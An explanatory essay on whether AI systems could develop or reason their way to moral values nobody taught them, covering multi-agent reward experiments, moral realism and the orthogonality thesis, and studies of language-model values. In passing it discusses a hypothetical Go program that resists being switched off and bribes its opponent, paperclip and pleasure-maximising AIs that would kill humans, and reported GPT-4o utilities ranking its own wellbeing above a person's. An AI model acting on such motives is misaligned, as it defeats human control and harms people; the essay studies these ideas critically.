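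Hughes and colleagues put an agent in a room full of apples, with a button that would send the remaining apples to another agent. Selfish agents had no reason to press it, because doing so could only reduce the number of apples they got. Agents with a guilt penalty, which lowered their reward when they had more than the other agent, often pressed it. But their designers had written this generosity into the reward, and it was a preference for equality more than for anyone's welfare. The penalty shrinks as much when the richer agent loses an apple as when the poorer one gains one. In a related game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, though they gained no apples themselves.

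The evolved rewards in Cleanup come closest to concern for others that nobody programmed. But rewarding an agent for others' success doesn't prove that it learned to pursue that success. It might have learned to clean rivers without caring who ate the apples, just as the CoinRun agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Researchers could test this by putting the agent in a new game where cleaning is useless and helping requires a different action.

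## Could an AI reason its way to moral values that nobody taught it?

The agents in the previous section developed whatever behaviour their rewards favoured. A more hopeful idea is that a sufficiently capable AI would work out for itself what is right, and then do it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. AI systems can discover facts that nobody taught them.
2. There are moral facts, which are true whatever anyone thinks about them.
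3. Reasoning, perhaps combined with observation, can reveal those facts.
4. A system that discovers them will act on them.

If all of these are true, a capable enough AI would come to act morally without a teacher.

Results from games, code and simulated worlds support the claim that AI systems can discover facts unaided, at least when they can find out that they are wrong. The rest of the argument depends on philosophy. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) calls the other three premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral facts. Häggström stresses that the argument needs all three premises. Someone who gives each a 60% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all three together only 0.6³ ≈ 22%.

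### Why AlphaZero is a weak analogy

AlphaZero found strong moves that no person had shown it by comparing its predictions with the actual results of its games. A similar system could perhaps find moral truths that people have missed if it could check its predictions of how right an action is against correct answers, but nobody has a rule that supplies those answers.

If people rate an AI system's actions, they teach it their own morality. If designers score the actions with a measurement, such as the number of lives saved, they have already decided what matters. If copies of the system vote on the actions, training can reinforce a shared mistake, as it did when language models were trained using agreement among their own answers.

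In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen describes a more general form of this problem. He points out that learning requires a standard of correctness. A system's final goal is the thing it pursues for its own sake. If the system gives up that goal because the goal fails to meet some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If it had no such standard, the change was arbitrary and the system learned nothing. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma", after the 18th-century philosopher David Hume.

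*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers letting agents evolve in a simulated society and selecting those that seem most moral. The designers would still need a criterion for "most moral", and there may be no way to rank agents by how moral they are.

Systems can learn mathematics, even though it has no opponent or final score, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Ethics has a weaker test, consistency. Someone who believes that promises are always binding and that it is fine to break a particular promise has to give up one of those beliefs. But many incompatible outlooks can pass this test. Petersen mentions an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who consistently tries to cause as much suffering as possible.

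Because there is no agreed test for moral claims, success at Go or at proving theorems is little evidence that the same kind of training would work in ethics. Moral facts could still exist without such a test. For most of history, people had no way to test what stars were made of, but there was still a right answer.

### Hume and Street on moral facts

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume observed that writers on morality often move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. He asked how the second kind could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it".

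Suppose a robot knows that a stove is hot, that a child is about to touch it and that burns hurt. It can deduce that the child will be in pain, but not that anyone ought to stop the child, unless it also accepts that people ought to prevent pain. Learning more about stoves, nerves or children would only give it more facts about how things are.

Hume's point rules out deriving moral knowledge entirely from non-moral facts. Some basic moral claims could still be true, and a reasoner might recognise them directly, as some people think we recognise that a whole is larger than its parts. But anyone who believes this has to explain why we should trust such recognition.

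*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) gives a reason to doubt that an AI could reason its way to moral values nobody taught it. Evolution has strongly influenced what people value, such as their children's welfare. Realists, who hold that moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes, therefore have to explain how this influence relates to those facts. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists could reply that evolution favoured people who could detect moral facts, but a simpler explanation is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring was objectively good. Street concludes that antirealist theories, on which value depends on our attitudes, fit better with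 what we know about evolution.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies that realists can keep their view whether or not pleasure is good and pain is bad. If pleasure is good and pain is bad, evolution gave us some true moral beliefs by making us feel both and care about them, without having to detect moral facts. If pleasure is not good, realists can admit that evolution misled us. This reply shows that Street's argument does not refute realism, but it does not settle which of the two cases we are in.

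Training would influence an AI that learned from scratch much as evolution influenced us, so its lack of human instincts would not necessarily make it better than we are at finding moral truth. The two agents in the nine-square room preferred different doors only because their designers gave them different rewards, and neither reward was connected to a moral fact. If value depends on attitudes, two AIs with different starting attitudes could both reason perfectly and still disagree about what to do.

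### Petersen's argument from coherence

Petersen offers a more optimistic argument that doesn't require moral facts. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and it has several steps:

1. Most goals are too complicated to program in full. Even an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible would have to know whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a world with no paper left.
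2. The AI must therefore learn the details of its goal. It can avoid Hume's dilemma by looking for coherence, which means making its beliefs and possible goals fit together as well as possible. Petersen thinks this standard is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.
3. Coherence extends over time. Someone who did not care about pain on future Tuesdays would book a painful operation for a Tuesday, then try to cancel it when the day came. A coherent agent has to make plans that its future self will carry out.
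4. Software can be copied and changed, so an AI will see no sharp line between its future self and a successor that carries on its goals. In the same way, it will see itself as the successor of the people who designed it, and their purposes will help it work out its own.
5. Those people also took their goals partly from others. The AI will end up trying to reconcile the goals of everyone, which Petersen says is close to what ethical reasoning is.

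Petersen's paperclip maker would realise that its designers wanted paperclips for holding paper, and would stop before it turned the users into raw material. But understanding its designers' purpose wouldn't necessarily give an AI a reason to share it. People know that evolution favoured having many descendants, and they still use contraception. Even if an AI saw no sharp line between itself and others, it wouldn't have to give everyone's goals equal weight.

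Petersen recognises that a chain of plausible claims is less plausible than any one of them, and puts the chance that superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also makes an exception for simple goals that designers can specify exactly. Winning at chess is such a goal, so his argument gives no reason to expect better values from a much more capable AlphaZero.

### The orthogonality thesis

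Bostrom (2003) wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that if ethics is a matter of thinking, a superintelligence could easily think about it better than people do. But even if moral facts exist and an AI discovers them, it might not act on them.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" here means that the two can vary independently, like the axes of a graph. By intelligence, he means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. A system could use these skills to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple system might have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

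The thesis fits with another of Hume's views, that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire. If that is true, an AI could believe that lying is wrong and have no motive to stop. However, Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on this view. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system might plan brilliantly but lack the ability to understand them fully. It might also have other desires strong enough to override moral motives.

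The thesis is hard to refute partly because it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI often treat what is possible as likely, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. If the thesis is true, an AI that discovered moral facts would not be guaranteed to act well, but it might still be likely to, depending on how people had built and trained it.

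### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense, which they call instrumental intelligence. But they think an AI would need a more general intelligence to escape human control, and that such an AI could also think about whether its goals were worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that it could win by bribing its opponent. These thoughts already go well beyond the game, so Müller and Cannon ask why the program would stop there and not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They point out that people reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly.

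Häggström replies that an AI reflecting on its goals needs a criterion to judge them by. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It will judge both goals by which one leads to more paperclips, and it will usually keep the goal it has. It might switch if a more powerful AI offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return and threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise, but it would still be switching for the sake of paperclips.

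Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from coming to accept it. A superintelligence could consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but would reject it as false. Whether it accepts that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim may be false. If it means "reduces the total of pleasure minus suffering", the AI might accept the claim and carry on with its plans anyway, because it cares only about Go.

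Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular. He assumes that an AI can keep a fixed final goal however much it understands, but that assumption would be false if moral facts motivated every sufficiently intelligent agent.

Müller and Cannon are right that a generally intelligent system could question its goals, but its conclusions would depend on the motives it already had. People who reconsider an ambition usually weigh it against other motives, such as love for their families. An AI might also have several motives, since training doesn't always produce a single clear goal. In the CoinRun agent, for example, the part that chose actions and the part that estimated rewards favoured different places. An AI with mixed motives might revise its goals much as people do.

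An AI's goal might shift as it reflects and eventually settle. Under the orthogonality thesis, it could settle almost anywhere, while if the Tall Order is true, all AIs settle on the same morality. Following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, Häggström describes a possibility between these extremes, in which there are a limited number of stable goals. Designers would then have to make sure that an AI started out near a good one.

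Even if every AI reached the true morality, people might not like the result. Häggström cites a scenario from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. An AI that acted on this might turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. It would kill all humans, because the matter in our brains could produce more pleasure in another form.

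### Wei Dai and Byrnes on starting instincts

In the comments on Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton, he and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, discussed how much an AI's starting point matters. Byrnes suggested that designers could give an AI social and moral drives that resemble ours in some ways, let it learn and reflect, and accept whatever it ended up wanting. He thinks people do ethics by combining their instincts, the source of every "ought", with what they learn about the facts through reasoning and observation. He argued that if this process can lead to good results in people, it can also do so in an AI.

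Dai objected that this plan bets the future on one theory of morality. If moral realism is true, he argued, an AI's starting instincts matter less than whether it can eventually find moral truths and be motivated by them. He wanted developers either to wait until philosophers had settled the question or to find a plan that would work whichever theory was correct. He also worried that an AI with a brain-like design might still be bad at philosophy, because nobody yet understands what makes philosophical reasoning good.

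Byrnes doubted that governments could stop the development of such AI, so he called his plan possibly the least bad option, though he did not claim that it was safe.

Dai is right that moral realism would change what designers should aim for. But his claim that instincts wouldn't matter requires more than the existence of moral facts. If Hume was right about motivation, an AI would also need a desire to do what is right, and that desire would be one of its starting instincts. Other instincts could affect whether it looked for moral truths, because an agent pursuing another goal might see no reason to spend time on them.

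### What an AI would still have to observe

The distinction between universal structure and contingent information suggests a further limit. This is an inference from the argument about two worlds with different words for a dog, and nobody has tested it on moral beliefs.

Two worlds could be identical except that people in one want their families to bury them and people in the other want to be cremated. Because such wishes can vary, an AI can learn what particular people care about only by observing or asking them. A moral truth that held for every reasoner would be the same in both worlds, so this argument doesn't rule out discovering it by reasoning alone, though it doesn't show that this is possible.

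Most moral decisions would require knowing both universal moral truths and facts about the people involved. Suppose it is a universal truth that we should respect people's wishes about their own bodies. An AI that had worked this out would still have to find out what a person wanted before arranging their funeral.

Gabriel argues that, because people hold very different moral beliefs, designers should mainly try to find fair principles that everyone can endorse on reflection, rather than identify the true ones. If he is right, observation matters even more, because an AI can't know which principles people could all endorse without knowing something about those people.

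Researchers could look for universal moral truths by training many AIs from scratch, in different worlds and with different rewards, to see whether they reach the same principles. But agreement would be hard to interpret. If they all learned to keep promises, they might have found a moral truth, or just a habit that is useful to agents that meet repeatedly, as cooperation can be in the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers would have to check whether the AIs still kept promises when they could break them safely and profitably.

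### Unintended values in language models

Some researchers have reported that language models already have values nobody chose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, for many different pairs. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

chance of preferring x to y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

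Φ converts the result into a probability. If the average utilities are 1.0 and 0.2 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 87% of the time. A model that answered at random, or preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, would fit the formula poorly. Larger models generally fitted it better, which the researchers interpreted as coherent values emerging.

Some of these values were disturbing. According to the fitted utilities, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

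One objection is that the answers may depend on how researchers ask the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested methods for measuring language models' cultural values and found that the results were very unstable when the format changed. Forcing a model to choose is especially risky because a model with no real preference still has to pick an outcome, so a slight bias in how it reads the wording could look like a ranking of human lives. Consistent answers also don't show that a model would act to bring about the outcomes it picks, which is what having values means here.

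Even if GPT-4o did have these values, it would not have developed them without human input, because like other chat models it had learned from human writing and human judgements. The results suggest that such training can have effects its designers didn't intend, which is important for safety. But unintended values can still be learned from people, as when a child picks up a prejudice from overheard conversations.

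### Moral judgements without labels

A second study seems closer to untaught morality because it used no human labels in training. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, started with four models that had only been through pretraining. They gave them claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" and used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization to label each claim true or false. In simplified form, the method looks for the labels with the highest score:

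score = Σ log p(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labels) − penalty for contradictions

The probabilities come from the language model. Suppose it predicts the label of each of three related claims from the other two labels, and gives the actual labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to a score of about −0.43. If the method reverses the middle label, the new label has a probability of only 0.2, and the other two become harder to predict, at 0.6 each. The score falls to about −2.63, so the original labels are better. The method starts with a few random labels, adds or changes others, and keeps most changes that raise the score. It occasionally accepts a worse score to avoid getting stuck.

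On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, the resulting labels agreed with the human answers at least 81% of the time for all four models. Agreement was lower when the chat versions of the same models were asked directly. The table shows some results from another benchmark, ETHICS. In the table, "before" means asking the pretrained model directly.

| Model | Type of question | Before | With the method |
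|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Everyday morality | 65% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Duties and justice | about 58% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Which outcome is more pleasant | 52% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | Everyday morality | 67% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | Which outcome is more pleasant | 49% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Which outcome is more pleasant | 76% | 82% |

The models that Alizadeh and colleagues trained on these labels did about as well on most ETHICS tasks as models trained on human labels. This is good evidence that pretrained models contain more knowledge of human moral judgements than their direct answers show.

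The correct answers in both benchmarks were crowdworkers' judgements, so a high score means that a model predicted what those people thought. It isn't evidence that the model worked out morality for itself. For ETHICS, the crowdworkers were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excluded scenarios on which too few of them agreed. The method was therefore barely tested on difficult moral questions.

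These answers depended on the models' knowledge of human language as well as on coherence. A set of labels with every kind act marked wrong and every cruel act marked right could also be free of contradictions. The method tends to avoid such labels because the model has learned from human text which judgements usually go together.

Another of the study's tests points to the same source. Alizadeh and colleagues checked whether models affirmed the human rights of 213 groups of people. The pretrained models erred in 12.0% of cases, their chat versions in 9.9%, and the new method in 4.1%. All of them did better on statements that a group "should have" a right than on statements that the group has it. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned people's aspirations to treat everyone equally.

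The method also appears to work only for concepts already prominent in the pretrained model. A stronger test of untaught morality would use a network that had never seen human text, like the ones Cowsik and colleagues trained on computer programs. But such a network would have no words for right and wrong, so researchers would have to explain the question with examples that already contain human judgements.
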